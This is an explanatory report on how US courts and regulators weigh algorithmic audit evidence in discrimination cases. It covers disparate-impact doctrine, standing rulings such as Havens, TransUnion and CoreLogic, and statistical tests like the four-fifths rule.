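# How courts and regulators have weighed algorithmic audit evidence

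## What an algorithmic audit is and how it becomes evidence

An algorithmic audit systematically measures how an automated system behaves and compares that behaviour with a standard, such as equal treatment of women and men or the accuracy a seller has claimed. Companies and public bodies use automated systems to screen tenants and job applicants, set credit limits, flag insurance claims as possible fraud and decide who sees an advertisement. Someone who suspects that such a system treated them unfairly usually cannot see inside it, and one rejection proves little about a system that makes thousands of decisions. An audit can reveal a pattern across those decisions. Judges and agencies, mostly in the United States, have built up a record of whether they act on such evidence. That record is also relevant to dangerous-capability evaluations, a newer kind of test that measures whether an AI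 model can help with something seriously harmful, such as a cyberattack.

### Kinds of audit

In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development devised the "audit study" to detect racial discrimination in housing, and social scientists later applied it to hiring. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) trace this history in *Auditing Algorithms* and propose using the method on internet platforms. They note that researchers kept the early designs simple because lawyers would use the results. Researchers tossed a coin to decide which employer got which résumé and reported their findings as percentages, "so simple that even a lawyer or judge can understand them". The early housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, whereas an audit of an algorithm usually concerns one company's system, so its result could be evidence against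 that company.

Six kinds of audit recur in the legal record.

| Kind of audit | What the auditor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of past decisions | Compares outcomes between groups in existing records, often holding other factors constant | New York's financial regulator analyses Apple Card lending decisions for bias against women |
| Matched test cases | Submits cases that differ in one trait only | An employer receives two equivalent résumés, one from "Emily" and one from "Lakisha" |
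| Test accounts | Runs programs that pose as users and records what the platform shows them | Accounts with different stated ages browse a video site to see what it recommends to children |
| Survey of affected people | Asks people how the system treated them | Pollsters ask home insurance customers how long their claims took |
| Code inspection | Reads the source code or a plain description of it | An inspector checks which goal a recommendation system's designers set for it |
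| Developer's own tests | Measures the company's own system, before or after release | An AI developer tests a new model and publishes the results with it |

An opposing lawyer can find a weakness in each kind of audit. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021), written mainly for the British regulator Ofcom, describes several. Survey respondents misremember, and their answers seldom show what caused the treatment they describe. Test accounts only approximate real users. Code is less direct evidence than it seems, because even a large company's engineers rarely understand how all the parts of a platform work together, and it is hard to tell from code what the system does to people. The institute therefore recommends that regulators combine technical audits with interviews and internal documents.

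### The three steps of a disparate-impact claim

Most audits in the discrimination cases measure a difference between groups. They do so because of a legal theory called disparate impact, which makes a neutral practice unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification, regardless of intent. The theory suits software because a program can discriminate without anyone meaning it to.

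Disparate impact doctrine dates from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971). The power company required a high-school education or a pass in a standardised intelligence test for certain jobs. These requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and the company had not shown that either was related to job performance. The Court held that the requirements violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars employment discrimination, and that the employer's good intent did not excuse them. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), the Court made such claims harder to win. An employer now had only to produce some evidence of a business reason, and the workers had to persuade the court that the reason was not legitimate. Congress responded with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into Title VII and put the burden of proving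 the justification back on the employer.

The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, explains the disparate-impact test using the example of a stockroom that hires only people at least six feet tall.

1. The plaintiff identifies a specific practice and shows that it causes a substantial disparity. The height rule excludes far more women than men.
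2. The defendant justifies the practice. In employment this means showing that it is job related and consistent with business necessity: workers must reach the top shelves.
3. The plaintiff can still win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative would meet the same need. The stockroom could buy step stools.

The first step requires showing that the defendant's policy causes the disparity. In *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court required a "robust" causal link between the two, so that nobody would be liable for a disparity they did not create. An audit that finds a gap between groups but not its cause therefore covers only part of the first step.

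At the third step, the auditor needs an alternative system that works about as well with a smaller disparity. There is some reason to expect that one exists, because machine-learning researchers have found that many models can reach nearly the same accuracy on a task while producing different disparities between groups. But Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, report that the field has no efficient way to search for such models. The search is even harder for a plaintiff who doesn't have the defendant's data.

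Courts accept disparate impact claims under federal statutes on employment, age discrimination, lending and housing. But a claim under the Constitution requires proof of discriminatory intent, and under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, private plaintiffs cannot bring disparate impact claims against recipients of federal funding.

### From complaint to trial

In a US civil suit, a judge may consider the same audit several times, applying a higher standard each time. A suit against the insurer State Farm illustrates a lower standard.

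Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, sued State Farm in December 2022 after a long dispute over hail damage to her roof. She alleged that the software the insurer used to spot possible fraud subjected Black customers' claims to extra scrutiny. Her audit evidence was a survey that a research centre at NYU School of Law and a law firm, Fairmark Partners, had commissioned from the polling company YouGov in 2021. It covered 648 white and 151 Black State Farm policyholders in the Midwest, according to the insurance trade journal Carrier Management (2022). State Farm had asked 64% of Black respondents for additional material after they filed a claim, compared with 46% of white respondents. It had settled 30% of Black respondents' claims within a month, compared with 39% of white respondents' claims. Among Black respondents, 58% had dealt with its staff three or more times, compared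 with 49% of white respondents.

State Farm moved to dismiss the case, objecting to how the survey grouped its answers and arguing that the researchers might not have controlled for anything besides race. In *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois still let the main claim proceed. At this stage a judge takes the facts in the complaint as true and decides only whether they make the claim plausible. Judge Virginia Kendall wrote that the disparity had to be "plausible—rather than airtight", and that State Farm could explore the methodology later. She applied this standard very leniently. She called all three disparities statistically significant, though for the third the complaint put the probability of a chance result only at under 10%, twice the level researchers usually allow. The survey contained no information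 about State Farm's software, so for the link between the software and the disparities she accepted general allegations that anti-fraud algorithms are prone to bias.

The next stage is discovery, in which each side can compel the other to hand over relevant documents and data. If the plaintiff can get the company's own records, a better audit based on them may replace an outside audit made without the company's cooperation. Discovery can take years. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case file on *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, a judge limited the first phase of discovery to the tools State Farm used to separate suspicious or complex claims from simple ones. In January 2025 the court denied the plaintiffs' motion to compel further disclosure. Discovery was still going on in February 2026, more than three years after Huskey sued.

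If a case gets past discovery, the auditor normally appears as an expert witness, and the judge decides under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence whether the method is reliable enough to admit the testimony. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial. At this stage the plaintiff can no longer rely on allegations and must have evidence on every element of the claim from which a reasonable jury could find in the plaintiff's favour. At trial the plaintiff has to persuade the jury, or a judge sitting alone, that the claim is more likely than not to be true. A survey like Huskey's might therefore be more than enough to support a complaint but far too weak to prove the claim at trial.

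### Admissibility and weight

"The court accepted the audit" can refer to two separate decisions. The judge decides admissibility, which is whether the court may consider the evidence at all. Weight is how far the evidence, once admitted, persuades whoever decides the facts. *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (Baker and Hobart, 2025), part of the manual on scientific evidence that US federal judges consult, describes judges as evidentiary gatekeepers who should ask whether an AI application is authentic, relevant, reliable and material to the issue.

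*Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022) argues, using French law as its example, that an audit can provide strong proof and still be rejected by a judge. If a flight-booking site says it ranks flights by price, an auditor who finds a more expensive flight listed above a cheaper one has proved the claim false, and any judge can follow the proof. Checks of whether an algorithm follows a stated rule therefore carry high weight. But some of these checks need real people's data, such as résumés copied from the web, and a judge who thinks the auditor had no right to use the data may refuse to consider the results.

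If the site promises only to rank by "relevance", the auditor has to send many queries, build a model that imitates the site's behaviour, and study that model. The auditor can invent the queries, which reduces the privacy problem. But Le Merrer and colleagues expect a court to give the findings little weight even if it admits them. That seems right, because the findings describe the auditor's model, and the other side can always argue that the real system differs.

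### How a regulator's case differs

The judge dismissed Huskey's request for an order to change State Farm's practices because she was no longer a customer and so faced no future harm from them. An agency can enforce a statute without having been injured itself. It can also use subpoenas and similar orders to demand data before filing a case, although Chien and colleagues note that companies often respond with incomplete or inconsistent records.

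The Apple Card investigation shows why this access matters. Customers had complained that the card's credit decisions disadvantaged women. The New York State Department of Financial Services ran a regression analysis, a statistical comparison that holds factors such as income constant, and found no unlawful discrimination. For each complaint, the bank that issued the card could name the factors behind its decision, including credit score, debts and missed payments, and no outside auditor could have checked those explanations.

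Yet agencies seldom have to defend their own measurements in court, because their cases usually settle. In June 2022, the US Department of Justice announced a settlement with Meta over housing advertisements. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty under the Fair Housing Act, and agreed to build a system to narrow the gap between the people eligible to see an advertisement and those who saw it. The Federal Trade Commission likewise obtained an agreed order barring the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years.

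Federal agencies have also pulled back from disparate-impact enforcement. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give it low priority, and that December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for recipients of federal funds. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition that opposes the policy, points out in its critique *Trump's Executive Order* that the underlying statutes still stand and that state attorneys general and private parties can still enforce them. A larger share of disputes over audits will therefore probably arise in private and state suits.

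### What the record consists of

Readers of this record need to distinguish complaints, settlements and judgments on the merits. A complaint contains one side's allegations. A settlement is an agreement, which a company may sign to save money or avoid publicity. The insurer Allstate, for example, denied charging minority customers unfairly high premiums but still agreed in 2007 to adopt a new pricing algorithm. Only a judgment on the merits shows that a court weighed the evidence and decided whether it was sufficient. Chien and colleagues overstate a ruling when they write that the State Farm plaintiffs have "demonstrated a probable likelihood that their allegations have merit". The judge had made the much weaker finding that the allegations were plausible.

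Their study is nonetheless the most useful count available. They searched the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis, up to 16 May 2025, for documents that mentioned algorithms repeatedly and in connection with discrimination or bias. The search returned 88 results, including duplicates. They removed cases where the algorithm or the discrimination was incidental, and added actions found through Google, government websites and another legal database. They also included complaints that outside groups had filed with regulators. The final set contained fifteen civil enforcement actions, on subjects from tenant screening to parole.

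Seven of the fifteen had settled by May 2025 and four were pending. One was on appeal, a court had dismissed one, and one was listed only as closed. The last was the Apple Card investigation. The figure of seven is slightly uncertain because the study's table lists a mortgage case against Navy Federal Credit Union as settled, while its text describes the case as ongoing. The list contains no final judgment in which a court weighed the statistics and found discrimination. The case on appeal, a challenge to a tenant-screening tool sold by CoreLogic, came closest to a full test, since it had gone to trial.

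The list of fifteen actions is short, and Chien and colleagues say it is not exhaustive, because many state court files and agency records never reach a searchable database. Not every action rested on an audit. One was a doctor's complaint about the algorithm that matches graduates to psychiatry training posts. The sample cannot show how often audits succeed in court, but it suggests that parties have rarely had to prove one there.

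## Who may sue when an audit finds a disparity

Courts dismiss some cases without examining the audit, because the plaintiff lacks standing, the right to bring the case. Federal courts derive the standing requirement from Article III of the Constitution, which limits them to "Cases" and "Controversies". A plaintiff must have suffered, or be likely to suffer, an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. The injury must be concrete, meaning real rather than abstract, and particularised, meaning that it affects the plaintiff personally.

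To sue, a person must generally show that they were injured themselves, and audits are poor evidence of this because they compare rates between groups. Suppose a screening tool rejects 30 of every 100 Black applicants and 20 of every 100 white applicants. The audit shows ten extra rejections, but not which ten of the thirty people would otherwise have got an apartment. Any of the thirty could probably sue, since losing an apartment is an injury, but they may never learn that software played a part. The researchers who ran the audit know about the disparity, but the tool did not injure them.

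### Testers and housing groups

Fair housing law long eased this problem by letting the investigators sue. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), a Virginia non-profit called Housing Opportunities Made Equal (HOME) had sent two employees to ask about apartments in a suburb of Richmond. They were testers, checking whether the owner steered Black and white applicants to different buildings, and neither wanted an apartment. On three dates in March 1978, the owner's staff told Sylvia Coleman, who was Black, that nothing was available, and told R. Kent Willis, who was white, that there were vacancies.

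The Fair Housing Act makes it unlawful to tell "any person", because of race, that a home is unavailable when it is not. A unanimous Supreme Court held that Congress had thereby given everyone a right to truthful information about housing. Coleman could sue over the lie even if she had expected it. Willis could not sue as a tester, because he had heard the truth. (Coleman's victory did her little good as a tester, since she had missed the Act's 180-day deadline for that claim.)

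HOME could sue as well. It ran a counselling and referral service for people looking for homes, and the Court held that if the steering had "perceptibly impaired" that service and drained its resources, HOME had an injury of its own. Lower courts came to read this broadly, and some accepted that an organisation had standing whenever a defendant's conduct frustrated its mission and led it to spend money in response. That test covered most groups that paid for an investigation.

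Often nobody in an algorithmic audit is in Coleman's position. Invented profiles and test accounts have no rights under the Fair Housing Act, and it is uncertain whether the researcher who operates them could claim to have personally received the false information. Coleman's right also came from the wording of one section of that Act, and other discrimination laws may not contain an equivalent.

### Concrete harm and the cost of investigating

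In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a company's breach of a statute does not by itself give the people concerned standing in federal court. The credit bureau TransUnion had marked people's files as possible matches for a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals, after comparing only first and last names. The class contained 8,185 people, and an auditor inspecting their files would have found the same error in all of them. The Court allowed 1,853 of them to seek damages for TransUnion's careless procedures because it had sent misleading reports on them to other businesses. The other 6,332 could not, because no business had seen the label, so it had done them no concrete harm.

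Three years later, the Court considered organisations' standing in *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). Medical associations had challenged the agency's decision to relax the conditions for using mifepristone, a drug that ends pregnancies. They claimed standing partly because they had spent money opposing the decision, including on their own studies of the drug. The Court said that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning. It called *Havens* "an unusual case". HOME had not only campaigned but also run a counselling service, and false information from the property owner had interfered directly with that service. The Court compared HOME to a retailer suing a manufacturer that had sold it defective goods.

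### The Connecticut Fair Housing Center's claim

The CoreLogic case tested what this meant for a group that investigates algorithms. It had gone to trial and was on appeal when Chien and colleagues made their count. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for Connecticut, New York and Vermont, decided the appeal on 20 February 2026 as *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (2026).

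In April 2016 Carmen Arroyo asked to move from the one-bedroom apartment she rented in Windham, Connecticut, to a two-bedroom so that her son Mikhail could live with her. He had suffered a traumatic brain injury in an accident the year before. The building's manager, WinnResidential, screened him with CrimSAFE, a CoreLogic product that searches criminal records from more than 800 jurisdictions and reports those that meet criteria the landlord chooses. A landlord could count convictions up to 99 years old and charges up to seven years old, and could hide the details from on-site staff. CrimSAFE returned "Record(s) Found" for Mikhail, and WinnResidential rejected him.

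Arroyo learned only in December that the record was a shoplifting charge still pending in Pennsylvania. The following April she learned that the charge had been withdrawn. In its answer to her complaint to the state's human rights commission, WinnResidential said it did not know the facts behind such findings because it had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports. It let Mikhail move in fourteen months after the application, in June 2017.

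Arroyo and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, a non-profit that had helped her, sued CoreLogic in April 2018. They argued that rejecting tenants over criminal records had a disparate impact. Arroyo's claim concerned Hispanic applicants. The Arroyos are not Black, so the claim about Black applicants depended on the Center. The trial judge let the Center proceed under the generous reading of *Havens*, but after a ten-day trial ruled for CoreLogic on the race and national-origin claims.

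The Second Circuit held that the Center had no standing to sue. The Center had shown that it spent time and money investigating CoreLogic, helping people it suspected had lost housing because of the product, and preparing training on criminal-record screening. A former director had testified about its "diversion logs", which tracked the resources it moved from other work. But the judges found the case "indistinguishable" from *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*. In April 2025, five months after the oral argument, the Center had asked to drop its claims. The court refused, noting other courts' concern that parties could use late withdrawals to avoid an unwelcome precedent.

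Nearly eight years after the suit began, no plaintiff remained to pursue the claim about Black applicants. Arroyo had standing, but she lost because the court found that the landlord, not CoreLogic, had denied the housing.

A group whose only injury is the cost of an audit will now probably lack standing in federal court. *Havens* still supports claims by testers and by organisations whose own services the defendant has directly damaged. It can be hard to tell which organisations meet that second description. The Center had also helped individual home-seekers, including Arroyo, but the Second Circuit still classed its work as advocacy and "informational programming". An agency that places clients in apartments would have a better argument if it lost placements because a tool wrongly rejected its clients. A group can also sue on behalf of injured members, or find an injured person to sue and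 supply the audit and the lawyers. One of the lawyers on Arroyo's appeal came from the Center.

### Advertisements that people never saw

Finding an injured person is harder when the harm is not receiving an advertisement. Facebook lets users click on an advertisement to read why they received it, but someone who did not receive it gets no such explanation. Two federal appeals courts have reached opposite results on whether such a person can sue.

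Rosemarie Vargas, a disabled single mother of Hispanic descent in New York, looked for housing in Manhattan from August 2018 to April 2019, but her Facebook searches produced no Manhattan advertisements. In early 2019 she and a white friend sat together and searched Facebook Marketplace with the same criteria, and the friend received more advertisements for places Vargas would have preferred. Vargas and others sued Facebook, whose tools had let housing advertisers exclude categories of people such as women or parents. The trial judge dismissed the suit, calling it "fatal" that the plaintiffs had not alleged that suitable housing was available and advertised on Facebook when they searched (quoted in Goldman, 2021, *Facebook Defeats Lawsuit Over Discriminatory Housing Ads*).

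In *Vargas v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, reversed that ruling by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that Vargas could not be expected to name the missing advertisements, because her complaint was that Facebook had hidden them. The exclusion tools applied only to paid advertisements, and she had not said whether her friend's results were paid, but the majority thought it plausible that at least one was because Facebook carried so much paid advertising. If she could not prove that later, she would lose on the merits. The majority also rejected Facebook's defence under Section 230, the federal statute that protects websites from liability for what others post, because Facebook itself had created the categories and menus for excluding people.

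Judge Owens dissented, arguing that there may have been no suitable apartment on the market, or that no landlord may have advertised one on Facebook. Owens added that users could tell which results were paid because paid advertisements carry the label "Sponsored". This is fair criticism of the side-by-side search as an audit. The complaint described one search by one pair of users and did not record whether the results were paid, which was the most important fact about them. The majority, however, was deciding only whether the complaint could go forward.

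Neuhtah Opiotennione, a 55-year-old in Washington, D.C., was looking for a rental when several property companies aimed their Facebook advertisements at users aged 50 or younger. She never saw the advertisements. She bought a home in 2019 and later sued the companies for age discrimination. In *Neuhtah Opiotennione v. Bozzuto Management Company* (2025), the Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, Virginia and neighbouring states, unanimously held that she lacked standing.

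The plaintiff mainly argued that the companies had denied her "the same chance of receiving the ads as younger people". She cited cases in which courts had treated discrimination as an injury in itself, including one in which a city had barred contractors from competing for certain contracts. The Fourth Circuit answered that those plaintiffs had each personally lost something. Under her theory, anyone outside the target group could sue, although many younger users had not received the ads either. The companies had not refused any request from her, and the apartment details were on public websites.

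The Fourth Circuit distinguished *Vargas* in a footnote. Vargas had run a search and received less than a friend who ran the same one, while Opiotennione had scrolled through her News Feed and waited. The facts do differ, but the courts also treated uncertainty differently. The Ninth Circuit gave Vargas the benefit of the doubt about whether paid advertisements were missing. The Fourth Circuit thought it speculative that Opiotennione would have received any of the advertisements without the age limit, because the companies had also targeted people by interests such as pets or luxury goods, and Facebook's algorithm then chose who in the target group would see the advertisements. Judge Owens had raised a similar doubt about Vargas. Only *Opiotennione* is binding precedent, because the Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Vargas* is unpublished.

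Audits of advertising systems usually measure how the chance of being shown an ad differs between groups. Under *Opiotennione*, even a flawless audit of that kind would not by itself give any member of the disadvantaged group standing. A plaintiff would have to show what happened to them personally. A side-by-side search like Vargas's, with a record of which results were paid, is a simple way to do that.

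### The case for strict standing

The Supreme Court bases the requirement on the separation of powers, because federal courts exist to decide disputes, not to hear every complaint about how government operates. In *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* it warned that the associations' theory would let any organisation challenge almost any federal policy by spending "a single dollar". That reasoning applies less obviously to suits against private companies, but in *TransUnion* the Court argued that letting people enforce federal law over violations that had not harmed them would take enforcement decisions away from the executive branch, which answers to the public.

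An injured plaintiff can also improve the evidence. Arroyo's experience revealed facts that a comparison of rejection rates would not, such as who had set the criteria and how little the staff in her building could see. Strict standing rules can protect the people an auditor wants to help. The Center had lost at trial, in a suit that rejected Black applicants did not control. The Second Circuit removed that loss when it set aside the judgment on the Center's claim, but the court's ruling on causation would still be an obstacle for a future applicant.

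These arguments are weakest when injured people cannot discover their injury. The National Law Review's *SCOTUS Update* notes that the Supreme Court rejected the medical associations' argument that they must have standing because otherwise nobody could sue. The Court therefore accepts that some unlawful conduct may go unchallenged in federal court. Whether that is tolerable for hidden software depends largely on whether someone else can sue elsewhere.

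### Local consumer law

Article III binds only the federal courts, so state legislatures can open their own courts to more plaintiffs. The District of Columbia did so in its Consumer Protection Procedures Act. A "public interest organization" may sue on behalf of a class of consumers if those consumers could sue in their own right and the organisation has a "sufficient nexus" to their interests. In *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Hormel Foods* (2021), the District's highest court held that the legislature had meant this test to modify Article III's requirements. The Act also applies whether or not a practice misled or harmed any consumer.

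The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta under this provision in February 2025. Relying on an outside audit, it alleged that Meta's ad delivery system steered ads for for-profit colleges towards Black users and ads for public universities towards white users. Meta objected that the group had not identified any specific consumers who could have sued. Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court rejected that objection in her July 2025 *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*. She held that Black users of Facebook and Instagram in the District were a sufficient class, and that earlier decisions had let groups sue for the District's "general public". Meta also objected that nothing showed how many Black users in the District had received the ads. Williams answered that standing was a threshold question and did not depend on the strength of the case.

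No individual had to identify an advertisement she had missed. Opiotennione had sued partly under the same Act, but in federal court, where Article III applied to her claims. The choice of court may therefore help a plaintiff with an advertising audit more than better statistics would.

Meta has since raised a different objection, which could block this kind of suit against many online services. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) sued Meta under the same provision in April 2026. That suit is about scam advertisements, not discrimination, but the same standing rule applies. In its *Defendant's Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Its Motion* (2026), filed in June, Meta argues that Facebook users could not sue in the District themselves because they all accepted terms of service that send such disputes to courts in California, and that a group acting for them therefore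 cannot sue there either. Ben Winters, writing for the Federation, objects that the terms are fine print behind a link on the sign-up page and can change at any time.

Three 2025 rulings from the same trial court give Meta some support. Judges dismissed suits by the travellers' group Travelers United against Hilton, Hyatt and the car-rental company Avis because the customers had accepted similar terms. When Meta filed its motion, the Hilton and Avis cases were before the District's highest court, whose decision could settle the point. The Federation's case was undecided in late July 2026, when MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026) reported that the Federation was opposing dismissal.

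Judge Williams did not address this argument in the Equal Rights Center's case, where Meta challenged standing only over how the group had defined its class. If the argument succeeds, a platform could use its terms of service to keep public interest groups out of the District's courts. The argument would matter less for products like CrimSAFE, since the landlord is the customer and the applicants may have no agreement with the screening company.

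### Attorneys general

Like other public enforcers, a state attorney general can sue without showing an injury, so does not have to find a user who kept a record of the advertisements they were not shown. In 2026, a federal judge in California let attorneys general from 29 states take Meta to trial on claims that it had deceived the public and used unfair practices in designing Facebook and Instagram to addict children, according to The Next Web's *Judge clears states to try claim that Meta hooked children on Facebook*.

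A plaintiff with standing must still prove the case. The District of Columbia's attorney general sued Meta over outside developers' access to users' data, and a judge dismissed the case in 2023 for lack of "clear and convincing" evidence. MediaPost's *Court Restores D.C. Charges Against Meta* reports that a court later revived it. When an auditor takes findings to an attorney general, that office, not the auditor, decides whether to sue, which claims to bring and when to settle.

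## When a measured disparity counts as proof

A plaintiff with standing must still show that the disparity is substantial, and no federal discrimination statute sets a numerical threshold. Courts mostly rely on two measures, the impact ratio and the standard-deviation test, which can lead to different conclusions about the same data.

### The two measures

The impact ratio compares the rates at which a system selects two groups:

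impact ratio = selection rate of the less-selected group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

Under the four-fifths rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The ratio describes the size of the gap, but it takes no account of how many people the auditor counted. The standard-deviation test does:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. The square root is one standard deviation, roughly the gap that chance alone typically produces. z is the actual gap measured in standard deviations. Chance alone produces a gap of two or more standard deviations about one time in twenty.

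Two invented employers show how the measures can conflict.

| | Large employer | Small employer |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants who pass | 1,200 of 2,000 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Black applicants who pass | 260 of 500 (52%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| One standard deviation | 2.5 percentage points | 19.2 percentage points |
| Gap in standard deviations | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The large employer satisfies the four-fifths rule, yet chance would produce a gap that big only about once in 850 times. The small employer fails the rule badly, but one more passing Black applicant would have raised its ratio to exactly 0.8, and chance often produces gaps this large in groups this small.

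### Which result a court would credit

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Chien and colleagues write that the Supreme Court endorsed the rule in *Griggs*, but the Court decided that case seven years before the guidelines and set no threshold. It did not need one because the disparity was so large. Census figures showed that 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men, a ratio of 0.35.

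Under the Guidelines, a gap smaller than the rule's threshold can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant.

The standard-deviation test entered discrimination law through two 1977 Supreme Court cases. In *Castaneda v. Partida*, which concerned grand juror selection, the Court remarked that a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that chance was the cause. It applied the same reasoning to teacher hiring in *Hazelwood School District v. United States*. *Hazelwood* concerned intentional discrimination, but lower courts have since used the test in disparate-impact cases too.

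In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, considered whether a small but statistically significant gap is enough to show disparate impact. Boston's police department tested officers' hair for cocaine. Over eight years, about 1.3% of Black officers and cadets tested positive, compared with just under 0.3% of white ones. Black officers failed more than four times as often, but the impact ratio for pass rates was about 0.99. The court held that the gap was enough because chance could not plausibly explain it. It refused to require that the gap also be large in practical terms, reasoning that nobody had a workable definition of "large" and that an employer could still defend its test as a business necessity.

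The Second Circuit had been less receptive in *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991), which concerned a written exam for promotion to police sergeant. Of the 508 white candidates, 455 passed, as did 50 of the 64 Black candidates. The ratio of the Black pass rate to the white pass rate was 0.87, the same as the large employer's, and the gap was 2.68 standard deviations. The court considered this insufficient proof on its own, partly because the result would not have been statistically significant if two more Black candidates had passed.

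The large employer would probably lose this part of the case in either court. Sixteen more Black candidates would have had to pass for the disparity to fall below two standard deviations, so the result depends much less on a handful of outcomes than the one in *Waisome* did. Few courts would credit the small employer's figures without other evidence.

The disagreement between these courts matters more for automated systems because they process so many people. With 250,000 applicants in each group, pass rates of 60% and 59.7% differ by more than two standard deviations, so under *Jones* a company might have to justify a gap of 0.3 percentage points. That seems a heavy burden for so small a difference, although at that volume it amounts to 750 people. A plaintiff is safer reporting both measures, along with the number of people affected.

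### The Guidelines' uncertain future

The federal government is now dismantling the Guidelines. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called them unlawful and unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The office argues that liability for unequal results alone pushes employers to make decisions by race. It reads Title VII as covering only practices that suggest "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination", and as requiring a plaintiff to show from the complaint onwards that the practice itself caused the disparity.

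The federal government's personnel office, OPM, then removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations to make them consistent with the opinion. The Labor Department acted for a different reason: President Trump had revoked the executive order behind its rules for federal contractors in January 2025. The department's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations*, in effect since 26 October 2026, covers those rules, including its copy of the Guidelines. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, planned its own repeal. According to the National Law Review, the agency projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that by October the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

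Courts do not have to follow the Justice Department's opinion. Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VII in 1991, and that liability never came from the Guidelines. Without the Guidelines, private plaintiffs could still cite *Jones* and *Hazelwood*, and New York City would still require employers to publish the impact ratio for automated hiring tools. But employers would lose a federal benchmark that many have used for decades to check their own hiring.

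### Whom to compare

Both measures depend on a prior choice of comparison group, and *Hazelwood* shows how much that choice can matter. A school district in the suburbs of St. Louis had hired 405 teachers over two years, 15 of them Black. The trial judge compared the district's Black teachers with its Black pupils, who were also few. The Supreme Court rejected this and said the proper comparison was with qualified teachers in the relevant labour market. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact in AI Accountability Sources* quotes this passage alongside a similar one from *Wards Cove*.

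The parties still disagreed about the boundaries of that market. If it included the city of St. Louis, 15.4% of qualified teachers were Black, so the expected number of Black hires was about 62, and the shortfall exceeded six standard deviations. The district argued for excluding the city because its schools were making special efforts to recruit Black teachers. Without the city, the share was 5.7%, the expected number was 23, and the shortfall was less than two standard deviations. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the lower courts to decide which figure was right.

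The plaintiffs in *Wards Cove* compared the mostly non-white cannery workers at an Alaskan salmon company with the mostly white holders of better jobs there. As the Office of Legal Counsel recounts, the Court rejected that comparison because accepting it would leave many employers no practicable option except racial quotas. The comparison also did not account for whether the cannery workers were qualified for the other jobs or had applied for them.

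Actual applicants are usually the right group to study in an audit of a screening tool, since they are the people it screened. But a published requirement can discourage people from applying, so that applicant records understate its effect. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the Supreme Court accepted national height and weight figures as evidence against Alabama's minimum size for prison guards, which excluded about 41% of women and under 1% of men.

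Restricting the comparison to qualified applicants can eliminate a gap. Suppose that 150 of the large employer's white applicants and 100 of its Black applicants lacked a licence that the job legally requires, and all of them failed. Among licensed applicants, the pass rates are 64.9% for white applicants and 65% for Black applicants. This adjustment is fair if nobody disputes the need for the licence, but it would be circular if the plaintiff were challenging that requirement. For the same reason, a defendant whose software rejects people with low credit scores should not be able to define "qualified" as having a high score.

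### Subgroups and repeated tests

The choice of groups to compare can also determine whether a test finds a disparity. Suppose a company lays off 20 of its 100 workers under 40, 10 of its 100 workers in their forties and 30 of its 100 workers aged 50 or older. Federal age-discrimination law protects workers from the age of 40. The layoff rate is 20% both above and below that threshold, so comparing those two groups shows no disparity. Yet workers aged 50 or older are laid off at twice the rate of all younger workers, a gap of about three standard deviations.

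The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, considered this problem in *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works* (2017). The company, which made car glass, had laid off about 100 salaried employees in 2009, and several who were over 50 sued. It argued that federal age discrimination law compares only people over 40 with people under 40, as three other appeals courts had accepted. The Third Circuit disagreed, holding that the law protects individuals and that an employer cannot excuse harm to its oldest workers by favouring those in their forties.

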